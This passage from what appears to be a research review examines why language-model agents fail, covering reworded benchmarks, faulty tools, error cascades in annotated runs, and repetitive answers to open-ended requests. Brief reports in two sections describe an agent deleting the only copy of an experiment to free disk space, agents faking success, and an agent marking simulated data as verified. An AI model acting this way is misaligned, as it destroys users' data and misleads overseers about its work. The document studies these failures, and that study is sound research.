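and the score for a family is the product of this figure over its four questions. It is the chance of getting 16 tries out of 16 right. Suppose a model answers three of the questions correctly every time and the fourth five times out of six. Its ordinary accuracy is 23/24, or 96%. For the fourth question, however, $\binom{5}{4}/\binom{6}{4}$ is 5/15, so the family scores only 33%.

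The five best models, all from OpenAI and Google, were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On the stricter measure they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

Most of this fall comes from requiring a model to get all four questions in a family right, so it isn't proof that rewording a question confuses the models. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of answering a given question correctly four times in a row. If its failures on the four questions in a family were independent, it would score about 77% on families, slightly below its actual score. The variants were also about as hard for the models as the originals. Kelly and colleagues wrote both from scratch, so the originals were no more familiar to the models than the variants.

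Small changes sometimes matter, though. Astra scored 97.8% with one try and 97.9% when it needed only one success in four, so it failed certain questions on nearly every try, even though it could answer others in the same family. Different companies' models often failed the same question. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models got the same question wrong. The models failed it in 78 of 108 tries, compared with 11 failures on the family's other three questions combined.

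On this test, the habit that Wu and colleagues were looking for, answering the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked, is now a minor source of error. Current models did this, or accepted a false premise, in 8% of their wrong answers, while errors in visual perception made up 73%. In a typical case, the model gives the textbook solution to a well-known riddle whose key condition has been changed. Both figures are approximate because another language model labelled the errors. Kelly and colleagues also selected questions that at least one mid-2026 model had got wrong, so everyday questions would probably produce a different mixture of errors.

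### Tools that stop working

An agent can know the rules of a task and still fail because a tool no longer does what it used to. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools for looking up facts such as the status of an order. An agent cannot see all the tools at once, so it describes the information it has or wants and receives a list of up to 30. It must chain at least five tool calls to reach the answer.

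The researchers then blocked some of the tools used to reach the answer, always leaving at least one route open. They replaced each blocked tool with one that returned an error message, silently returned a wrong value, or did a related but different job. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks with nothing blocked, about 30% when only one route remained, and 11.4% when that route was the longest one. Blocking doesn't explain all of the drop from about 30% to 11.4%, because the models generally did worse on tasks with longer solutions even when every tool was available.

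Of the three kinds of replacement, silent wrong values did the most harm. Agents never passed on an error message as if it were data, but after a silent failure, GPT-5.4 used the false value in a later call 56% of the time. Some of these values should have been easy to spot, such as a refund status of "tuna".

When GPT-5.4 failed a task with blocked tools, it usually gave up and said it could not determine the answer, although it had been told that every task could be solved. In 71% of the cases where an agent in a failed run made a useless call, it had already come across a tool that would have helped. Telling agents to continue when they stopped with a wrong answer raised most models' scores by less than five points.

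*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, July 2026) describes a simpler test, in which the agent only has to switch tools. The agent handles scheduling requests for 90 turns, using three groups of tools that do the same job under different names. Only one group works at a time, and the working group can change after turns 15, 40 and 65. Nobody tells the agent about the change, but calls to the wrong group fail.

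After each change, Ye measures the share of the agent's calls that go to the working group, then multiplies these shares together. An agent that sent half its calls to the right group after each of two changes would score 0.25, even if it completed every request. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.14 when the second change was to a group that had never worked before, but it still completed 87% of the turns that followed because it called the working tools alongside others. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed only 39%, and more often didn't call the working group at all.

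Ye then added an instruction to keep using whichever tool had last succeeded and to change groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, while the two weaker models barely improved. GPT-5.5 was evidently already able to follow the change, but by default it tried several tools each time, which is wasteful but not unreasonable when any of them might fail.

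### Tools that return false answers

When a tool call fails, the agent at least has a sign that something is wrong. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models tools that returned plausible but false answers. For example, they edited search results about the current German chancellor to name Olaf Scholz, who had left office. On average, the models repeated the false answer in 68% of cases. Even when they had given the correct answer without searching, they gave it up 56% of the time. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results.

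Four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) adopted the false answer about half the time in a smaller version of the search test, and abandoned a correct answer in 33% to 40% of cases.

Trusting a search engine is often sensible, because a model's own knowledge goes out of date. The researchers also used the same false answer each time a question was searched, so searching again would tend to confirm it. Trusting a tool that ran code to do arithmetic is harder to defend. Four of OpenAI's smaller models could solve roughly nine problems in ten without the tool, yet they accepted its wrong results on about half or more of the problems they could solve. In some runs the model's reasoning included doubts about the tool's result and even the correct value, but the final answer repeated the false one without a warning. Instructions to verify results reduced the problem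 for all the tools, with little loss of accuracy when the tools were right.

### A simulator with missing physics

In scientific work, a faulty tool may give results that look normal. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) gave agents the standard laboratory problem of measuring how well a material conducts and stores heat. The agent receives data from one heating experiment and can design four more. It also has a simulator, in which it adjusts the material's properties until the simulated temperatures match the measured ones. It then reports each property with a range meant to have a 95% chance of containing the true value.

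In some tasks the simulator leaves out part of the physics, such as a glued joint in the sample or heat lost through its sides. A fit can still match the data closely while getting the values wrong. In one case with a hidden joint, the best fit put the conductivity 12% too low. The sample is itself a more detailed simulation, so the researchers know the correct values exactly.

The table shows how often the models' ranges contained the true value when the simulator was wrong. A model that judged its own uncertainty perfectly would score about 95%. The last two columns are for a higher reasoning setting, which is the highest available except for Opus 5.5.

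| Model | Default setting | Tokens written | More reasoning | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 20,800 | 98% | 98,300 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 3,300 | 100% | 19,200 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 3,500 | 97% | 47,200 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 2,700 | 89% | 86,100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 7,400 | 90% | 95,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 8,200 | 45% | 12,200 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 800 | 21% | 8,200 |
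| Muse Glimmer 30B | 20% | 15,900 | 17% | 20,000 |

At their default settings, only Fable 5.2 and Astra were reliable, and not because they gave wider ranges. Astra's typical error was about 0.2%, compared with 17% for Opus 5.5, and its ranges were no wider.

In one task, the material conducted heat better as it got hotter, but the simulator used a constant conductivity. Opus heated the sample strongly in every experiment and reported a conductivity of 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75. The true value at room temperature was 0.70. Astra also ran experiments with gentle heating, which kept the conductivity nearly constant, and reported 0.70, with a range of 0.68 to 0.72. Opus could have found the answer from its own results, since extending the trend in its two fits back to zero heating gives 0.71.

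When Opus correctly named the missing physics, its ranges still missed the true value 23% of the time. Astra's ranges contained the true value 82% of the time even when it did not name the missing physics, because it had chosen experiments that the simulator could model.

Weston and colleagues also tried giving advice to the three Claude 5.5 models. Warning them to widen their ranges made no difference. Describing Astra's strategy brought their estimates closer to the true values, but their ranges also narrowed and missed those values nearly as often as before. More reasoning helped much more, but only in some models. Qwen3.8-27B already wrote about 70,000 tokens per task by default, and its ranges contained the true value 38% of the time.

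### Reciting or reasoning?

Many people conclude from results like these that language models recite rather than reason. They argue that a system with a general procedure for addition would add equally well in base 9 and base 10, so models, which do worse in base 9, must lack that procedure and be repeating what they have seen.

People have general procedures and still do worse on unusual versions, which is a problem for this argument. Ye's test draws on psychology research from the 1940s. In 1942, Abraham Luchins described how people who have learned one way to solve a puzzle keep using it when a better one is available. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, from the same decade, measures how well people adapt when the sorting rule changes without warning. People who tried the original questions in Humanity's First Exam made similar mistakes. When asked about an event that never happened, three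 out of four named a real treaty. On the questions that Kelly and colleagues kept, people were right 91% of the time, less often than the best models. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that people had low accuracy on some everyday problems about cause and effect. When asked again about questions they had got wrong, they gave moderately consistent answers, so their errors were not just noise.

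None of this shows that changing one convention hurts a person's performance as much as a model's. Most people would slow down in base 9, but with time and paper they would probably get most of the sums right. A fairer comparison would therefore test whether a model also recovers when it can work for longer. On the mathematical and symbolic questions in Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score rose from 55.1% with low reasoning effort to 97.5% with high effort. Opus 5.5 made a similar recovery with the faulty simulator. These recoveries are hard to explain if the models were only reciting, since thinking for longer gives them nothing new to recite. The models seem instead to have a general method that they can use but often don't. However, extra effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on visual questions by only three points.

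The harder a variant is than the original task, the weaker a low score is as evidence of recitation. Shift ciphers come closest to a fair test, because decoding a shift of 12 takes no more work than decoding a shift of 13. Addition in base 9 is somewhat harder than in base 10, because a person or a model can't use memorised sums and has to work them out. Brainfuck is much harder than Python for anyone.

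The evidence suggests that models have learned procedures that work beyond the versions of a task they have seen most often, but that they apply them less reliably when the task or the answer is rare. This is a serious problem for anyone deploying an agent. For instance, a high score on standard accounting tasks may overstate how well the agent will do at a company with one unusual accounting rule.

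Newer models have closed part of the gap, but it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better reasoning. Models can become familiar with a published test, as with the ARC-AGI-3 games. A model that now adds perfectly in base 9 may have learned a more general way to add, or it may only have practised base 9. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private for this reason.

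## A step-by-step record of 2,518 agent runs

Most of the tests described so far record whether an agent succeeded, but not where a failed run went wrong. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (September 2026) studied 2,518 runs in which people had marked the first wrong step, if they could find one. They conclude that an agent seldom recovers from its first mistake and often never notices it, so the run looks normal until it ends. This describes many runs fairly well, but it fits coding badly, and 43% of the failed runs have no such mistake.

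### Labelling the steps

The runs come from three domains. In the 565 software-engineering runs, the agent tries to fix a real problem reported on GitHub. The 1,851 computer-use runs come from Terminal-Bench, where the agent works through a command line rather than a graphical interface. In the 102 science runs, the agent analyzes biological data. Runs average 28 steps in software engineering, 33 in computer use and 10 in science, and the longest has 200.

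Five models from 2025 produced the coding and computer-use runs: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi K2. Newer models fail much less often. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven models of that generation solved 19% to 45% of a set of Terminal-Bench tasks, depending on the model and the harness. By the time of Rahman's paper, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each solved 81.8% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 at the first attempt. Nobody has yet published a comparable step-by-step record for the newest models, so it is unclear whether their remaining failures look the same.

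Rahman and colleagues count a step as a mistake if it meets three conditions. It must change something, so reading a file cannot be a mistake. It must be wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. And it must take the task off any path to a solution, although a later step may undo the damage.

In one run that Zhao and colleagues describe, an agent had to create a shared folder and began its command with `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights. The system returned `sudo: not found`, which means only that the program is not installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and created the folder somewhere else. Trying `sudo` was reasonable, so by Rahman's definition the mistake was the false conclusion.

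Two annotators looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often they agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. They scored 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was. If each annotator had found a mistake in half the runs, 0.77 would mean that they agreed on about 88% of them. (AI judges did far worse at finding the first mistake, though a small verifier called Scout improved with training.)

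For coding and computer use, the researchers also needed a label for every later step, which they adapted from two existing datasets. One comes from *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), whose annotators worked backwards from the failing test, asking at each point which earlier decision had led to the error. This is a sensible way to debug a program, but people who look for a chain of errors may be more likely to find one. Li and colleagues also discarded successful runs with fewer than ten steps, which makes failure look more common than it was.

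Finally, a language model sorted 6,967 mistakes by type and labeled each as a root fault (a new mistake) or a cascade error (one that follows from an earlier mistake).

### After the first mistake

Annotators found a first mistake in 1,122 runs. In 69.5% of these, the agent never recovered, meaning it did not solve the task. In 38.5%, its later reasoning never acknowledged the mistake, and in 72.6%, it kept issuing new actions or declared the task done. All three happened in only 13.7%. When agents noticed the mistake, an error message had usually prompted them. They caught it without a visible failure in only about one run in seven.

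One of Zhao's examples, a GPT-5 run, shows how a mistake can persist. The agent had to build a website inside a repository, a folder whose changes are tracked by the program Git. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message. The agent continued as if it were in the right folder and wrote every page of the site in the wrong one. The first sign of trouble came at step 23, when Git reported that the folder was not a repository.

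Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetition, make up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Errors of reasoning and planning are the most common first mistakes, at 46%, though they make up only 35% of all mistakes. As a run goes on, more of its mistakes result from earlier ones. The share that are root faults, meaning mistakes not caused by an earlier one, falls from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last.

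The 69.5% figure needs a comparison, because runs can fail without an identifiable mistake. The published totals give the following breakdown.

| | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| First mistake found | 343 | 779 |
| No first mistake found | 808 | 588 |

Runs without an identifiable mistake still failed 42% of the time. Mistakes are therefore associated with a higher failure rate, but they cannot account for all of the 69.5%.

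### Why coding agents recover more often

Coding agents solved the task in 72% of the runs in which they made a mistake, compared with 19% for computer-use agents. They did so even though they overlooked their mistakes 76% of the time, while computer-use agents usually noticed theirs.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A software project normally comes with tests that the agent can run. If the agent edits the wrong function, a test may fail and show the problem, and once the test passes, the agent knows the fix worked. It never has to reflect on its earlier reasoning. An agent setting up a server or a shared folder can inspect what it has done, but often has no ready-made test of whether the result is what the user wanted.

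Within each domain, noticing a mistake made almost no difference to whether an agent recovered from it. Coding agents recovered 76% of the time whether or not they noticed, in the subset of runs where this could be judged. Computer-use agents recovered 18% of the time when they noticed and 16% when they did not. Most of the noticing happened in computer use, where recovery is rare anyway, so pooling the domains misleadingly makes noticing look harmful. These results are in tension with the researchers' conclusion that agents fail largely because they cannot see their errors.

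The feedback explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differ in difficulty. Of the 565 coding runs, 259 contained a mistake, and 28% of those failed, or about 73 runs. Half of all failed coding runs had no identifiable mistake, so about 73 of the other 306 runs also failed, or 24%. Coding runs with a labelled mistake therefore failed only slightly more often than those without one. For computer use, the same calculation gives a failure rate of 81% with a mistake and about 50% without one. Computer-use agents failed more often than coding agents even when annotators found no mistake, so harder tasks probably explain some of the gap in recovery. Giving agents the same tasks with and without tests to run would be a fair way to check the feedback explanation.

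### Runs that end quietly

A silent failure is a failed run whose last step shows no sign that anything went wrong. Rahman and colleagues report that 84.1% of failed coding and computer-use runs were silent (a chart in the same paper shows 83.5%). The share was 70.7% for coding and 87.6% for computer use.

Most steps are correct even in runs that go wrong, which makes these figures less striking. A computer-use run with a mistake contains about 7.5 wrong steps out of roughly 35, so a random step would be correct 78% of the time. In coding it would be correct about 90% of the time, so the last step of a failed coding run is more likely than average to be wrong. Still, looking at the last step is a poor way for anyone supervising an agent to find out whether the run succeeded.

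A successful result can also hide damage. In one run, the agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The benchmark still scored the run as solved. A safety audit found 65 unsafe actions across all the runs. Three quarters were irreversible, and annotators had labelled 54% of the 65 as correct steps. Only 3 to 14 solved runs, depending on which AI judge did the audit, included an irreversible, destructive action. Some agents also faked success.

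### How mistakes cluster

In coding, a step is wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures are 5.3% and 58.1%. These rates can be used in a two-state Markov chain, a simple model that assumes the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the previous step was wrong.

Let $a$ be the chance of a mistake after a correct step, $b$ the chance after a wrong step, and $w$ the share of steps that are wrong in the long run. A wrong step follows either a correct step or a wrong one, so

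$$w = (1-w)\,a + w\,b, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad w = \frac{a}{1-b+a}$$

For coding, this is 0.030 / (0.596 + 0.030), or 4.8%, and for computer use it is 0.053 / (0.419 + 0.053), or 11.2%. The labels mark 737 of 17,117 coding steps (4.3%) and 6,257 of 57,622 computer-use steps (10.9%) as wrong. Because both sets of figures come from the same labels, their agreement is a check on the arithmetic more than on the model.

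If mistakes were independent, an agent could make just as many, but they would be spread out. The table compares the two patterns for a run of average length (28 steps in coding and 33 in computer use).

| | Coding | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run share of wrong steps | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Average streak of wrong steps, chain | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Average streak, independent mistakes | 1.05 | 1.13 |
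| Chance of a run with no mistakes, chain | 43% | 17% |
| Chance of a run with no mistakes, independent | 25% | 2% |
| Runs that actually had no labelled mistake | 54% | 55% |

Clustering is partly good news. For a given number of wrong steps, it leaves more runs free of mistakes altogether.

In the last row, the model predicts that 17% of computer-use runs should contain no mistakes, but 55% do. Differences in run length explain some of the gap, since short runs have fewer chances to go wrong, but probably not most of it. A more likely explanation is that some tasks produce many mistakes and others almost none.

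That matters because differences between tasks can make it look as if one mistake causes the next. Suppose an agent gets 1% of steps wrong on easy tasks and 21% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each, and that no mistake causes another. Across all the runs, a step would still be wrong 20% of the time after a wrong step and only 10% after a correct one, because a wrong step is a sign that the task is hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) raises the same concern about programs that predict whether a run will fail, since testing them on several tasks at once may reward them for recognising hard tasks. The jump from 5.3% to 58.1% is too large for this example to explain, but it should not be read as the effect of one mistake on the next.

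### Why one mistake can lead to another

The obvious explanation is that a mistake changes the agent's environment. Once GPT-5 was in the wrong folder, every page it wrote went to the wrong place, however good it was.

Researchers in robotics studied a version of this problem long before LLM agents existed. A robot that learns by imitation sees what an expert does in the situations the expert meets. If it then makes a mistake of its own, it may end up somewhere the expert never went, with no example to follow. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result that Ross and Bagnell had proved shortly before. If an imitator errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the expert's situations, its total cost over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by as much as

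$$T^2\epsilon$$

when each step costs between 0 and 1. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. If the learner is lost from then on, it gets all of the remaining $T-t+1$ steps wrong. Adding up the possibilities gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \approx \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

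as long as $\epsilon T$ is small. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected number of wrong steps is about 0.055 in a 10-step task and 4.9 in a 100-step task. The task is ten times as long, but the number of wrong steps is almost 90 times as high. If each mistake cost only a single step, it would rise tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1.

Growth in proportion to $T^2$ is a worst case. Ross and colleagues show that the total error can grow in proportion to $T$ if mistakes can be corrected within a few steps and the learner has practised correcting them. In their method, DAgger, the learner acts, the expert shows what to do in the situations the learner reaches, and the learner is retrained on the old and new examples together. They used it to teach programs to drive in a racing game and to play Super Mario Bros. This kind of practice cannot help in tasks where mistakes are impossible to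 correct.

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning are forms of imitation, so the argument applies to a language model that has had no other training. Reinforcement learning weakens the argument, because the model then practises in situations that its own actions created. The agents in Rahman's data were not lost in the strict sense the derivation assumes, since after a wrong step in coding, the next step was correct about 60% of the time. But a sensible next step does not necessarily rescue the task, just as a well-written page does not help a website that is in the wrong folder.

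### Models that see their own errors

A language model could also do worse after a mistake that changed nothing outside its context window. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) calls this self-conditioning and tests for it with a task that requires no planning. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds that to a running total.

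Suppose the first two words are worth 14 and −6, so the correct totals are 14 and 8. If the model writes 15 and then 9, its total is wrong after both turns, but the researchers count the second turn as correct because the model subtracted 6 properly. An early mistake therefore does not automatically count against later turns.

All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models that the researchers followed over many turns, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To test whether the growing length of the text alone could explain this, the researchers gave the models a record of their earlier answers with a chosen share of errors and measured their accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy was lower when the record contained more errors. Very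 large models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfectly accurate after a long history of correct answers but still did worse after a history of wrong ones.

The proposed explanation goes back to pretraining: if the text so far contains many arithmetic errors, another error is a likely continuation.

Reasoning models did not show the effect. When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL may have shifted the models from continuing the text toward getting the right result, or that the models may have ignored their earlier answers, which their reasoning did not refer to. The second explanation fits the finding that models without reasoning also improved when the researchers removed older turns from the context. Asking models to check their previous answers worked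 less well. It helped Gemma 3 at first but used up its context window sooner, and Qwen3 sometimes made new errors while checking.

It is hard to say how much self-conditioning contributed to the clusters in Rahman's data. It probably played some part, since Kimi K2 appears in both studies. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three more realistic benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, but these were cases of agents repeating earlier mistakes, which can have other causes. Most leading models now reason before they act, so self-conditioning may matter less than it did. But reasoning only gets an agent out of the wrong folder if it leads the agent to check where it is.

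### A turning point or gradual drift?

In *Capable but Unreliable* (February 2026), Lee disputes that a single early mistake usually decides a run. The study uses Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. In 515 of the 2,286 model-task combinations, the model succeeded at least once and failed at least once. Comparing the successful and failed runs within each of these combinations removes any effect of the task's difficulty or the model's ability.

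For each task, Lee lists the tools that more than half of the successful runs used, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the agent being scored. The agent's adherence to this usual path is the number of tools in both its run and the list, divided by the number in either. If the list contains three tools and the agent uses two of them plus one other, its adherence is 2/4, or 0.5.

Successful runs scored 0.060 higher than failed ones on average, which corresponds to a 5.3-point higher chance of success. The gap grew from about zero after the first tenth of the run to 0.012 at the halfway point, 0.015 at three quarters and 0.039 at the end, and only the last two were statistically significant. Runs that left the usual path earlier were no more likely to fail. Each unusual tool call also made the next one 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual. This estimate compares calls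 within the same run, so unlike Rahman's figures, it can't result from mixing easy and hard tasks. Lee concludes that agents drift off course gradually.

The evidence for clustering is good, but the evidence against decisive early mistakes is weaker. Lee's measure records only which tools an agent used, so it can't detect a mistake made with the right tools. The early gaps are uncertain but may be real, since the gap at the halfway point is nearly as large as the one at three quarters. An agent may also try unusual tools because it is already failing, which would produce a late gap whatever caused the failure. Finally, the sample excludes the 65% of combinations that failed on all three attempts, so it would leave out a model that makes the same fatal mistake every time.

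Lee's own example seems to show a turning point. In two runs of the same task, the model GLM-4.6 made identical choices for the first five steps. At step 6, the failed run fetched a web page in a different format, then made 32 more unusual calls and never wrote the requested file.

Still, Rahman's data give Lee some support. The annotators found no decisive mistake in 588 of the 1,367 failed runs (43%). Rahman and colleagues say these failures built up gradually through several weak decisions. That may be right, but the labels show only that the annotators found no single step that met the definition of a mistake, and they may have missed one in some runs.

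How often failed runs have a turning point seems to depend partly on whether annotators look for the cause of the failure or for something the agent should have known was wrong. Zhao and colleagues identified a decisive error in every one of 1,184 failed Terminal-Bench runs, at step 7 of 27 in the median case. Rahman's team found no turning point in 43% of failed computer-use runs, even though the two studies are not independent, since most of Zhao's runs came from the same collection that Rahman's team used. Zhao's annotators chose the decisive error knowing how the run ended, so an assumption that was reasonable at the time but proved fatal could count as an error for them and not for Rahman's annotators.

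It makes sense for developers to check an agent's assumptions before it builds on them if mistakes are early and identifiable, but monitoring the agent throughout makes more sense if it drifts. Lee estimates that restarting the least typical third of runs at the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%, but has not tried it.

### Evidence the agents did not use

Agents often have the evidence they need to correct their errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed. In 88% of those 68 runs, no agent acted on the evidence. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on regardless. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms remarked that the distances were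 "simulated" and then reported the gyms as verified.

Some agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so they soon went wrong again. This may be why noticing a mistake helped so little in Rahman's data. An agent can know something is wrong and still misdiagnose it. In 24% of the failed runs in Zhao's study, agents spent most of their remaining steps repairing the wrong problem. These repairs accounted for 39% of all steps wasted after recovery had become impossible.

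Allowing more steps does not solve this. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved 47.1% of tasks whether the limit was 40 steps or 150 or more. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agent would have restarted with the same fault.

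The study covers only failures, so it cannot show whether agents in successful runs ignore evidence just as often. Zhao's comparison suggests that they do not. Error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Among the runs with signals, agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs, but in only 37% of the failed ones (before the point of no return). Part of this difference is almost inevitable, since an agent that recovers from an error has usually responded to something. In 71% of successful runs, the agent made and corrected at least one error.

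### What failure categories add

Researchers have also tried to sort failures into standard categories. The best-known scheme for groups of agents is MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It has 14 categories, such as "step repetition" and "incorrect verification". A shared list lets developers count failures in the same way and see which ones a change to the system has reduced. If step repetition is common, for instance, developers could try the obvious remedy of adding a rule that stops loops.

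A category usually describes what a failure looked like, not how it began. Wang, Wen and colleagues labelled 44 of their runs "incorrect verification" and then traced each error to its origin. The error began with a poor decision by an agent in 16 runs, an invented fact in another 16, a garbled handover between agents in six, a misread result in four and faulty instructions in two. A better verifier might have caught all of these errors, but it would have needed to check different things, such as the source of a fact in one case and whether the agents were working on the user's question in another.

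Zhao sorts decisive errors by cause, attributing 57.9% to misused information, 32.8% to a lack of knowledge or ability, and 9.4% to obstacles in the environment. The largest single type, at 30.7%, was acting on an unverified assumption. This would be encouraging if it held for newer models, since checking an assumption is often easier than acquiring an ability. But unverified assumptions are hard to separate from missing knowledge, because an agent that does not know what `sudo: not found` means will also act on a false assumption.

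Such labels are less reliable when the categories are finer. Two AI judges agreed with a kappa of 0.66 when sorting the mistakes in Rahman's data into ten broad families, and 0.64 when separating root faults from cascade errors. For the individual types, 78 of which occurred, kappa was only 0.30, so Rahman and colleagues draw no conclusions from single types. Even the higher figures may overstate the labels' reliability, because both judges were Gemini models and could share biases.

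Human labels have a similar weakness when people start from a model's suggestions. Zhao's annotators reached kappas between 0.78 and 0.94, but they all reviewed the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which would tend to make their answers more alike. In the study by Wang, Wen and colleagues, Claude did all the labelling, and the study has no measure of its agreement with people on the same questions. The closest check compares Claude's choice of where the error began with human labels for the decisive step in 88 of the runs. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of those runs.

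Human labels can also attribute a failure to the wrong part of the system. While reading runs from Who&When, a public dataset of failures with human labels, Wang, Wen and colleagues repeatedly found that the model provider's content filter had blocked a request from the agent in charge, the run had crashed, and the harness had then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. A text search found the crash in 26 of 58 runs by one system, and 25 of those ended with such an answer. The human annotators had blamed an agent every time, most often the one that browsed the web.

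## Open-ended requests that bring the same answers

Most of the tasks so far had a right answer, even when a rule had changed or a tool had broken. Many other requests, such as those for a metaphor, a slogan or a product name, could be answered well in hundreds of ways. Yet language models keep giving the same few answers, and models from rival companies often give the same ones. The training that causes this probably also leads agents to fill gaps in their information with whatever is usually true.

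### Twenty-five models and a hundred requests

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. They gave 100 of them to more than 70 models and report on 25 in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, at settings that allow a good deal of randomness. To compare the answers, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two texts with lists $u$ and $v$ is

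$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have nothing in common.

In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a page about wealth and self-help. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models called it a river.

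Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that a similarity of 0.8 is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems. Jiang and colleagues had compared it with the similarity between answers to different requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even at a setting meant to increase variety. The answers still converge, but less than the first comparison suggested.

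They also point out that nobody had measured how varied people's answers to these requests would be. People may also give similar answers, as they have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### One-word answers

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids similarity scores by asking for a single word. The study gave 105 models, including some as recent as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, 96 requests such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees and hammer 95% of the tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one word accounted for at least 80% of the answers. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

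For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with American students surveyed around 2004. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Only 31% of the students named an oak first. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of them, but it appeared in only three of 828 model answers. The comparison is not exact, because the students listed as many examples as they could and the models gave only one. In one large exception, two thirds of the students named the United States as a country, and the models hardly ever did.

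Asking the models for something unusual mostly moved them from one shared answer to another. When 44 models were asked to name an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan.

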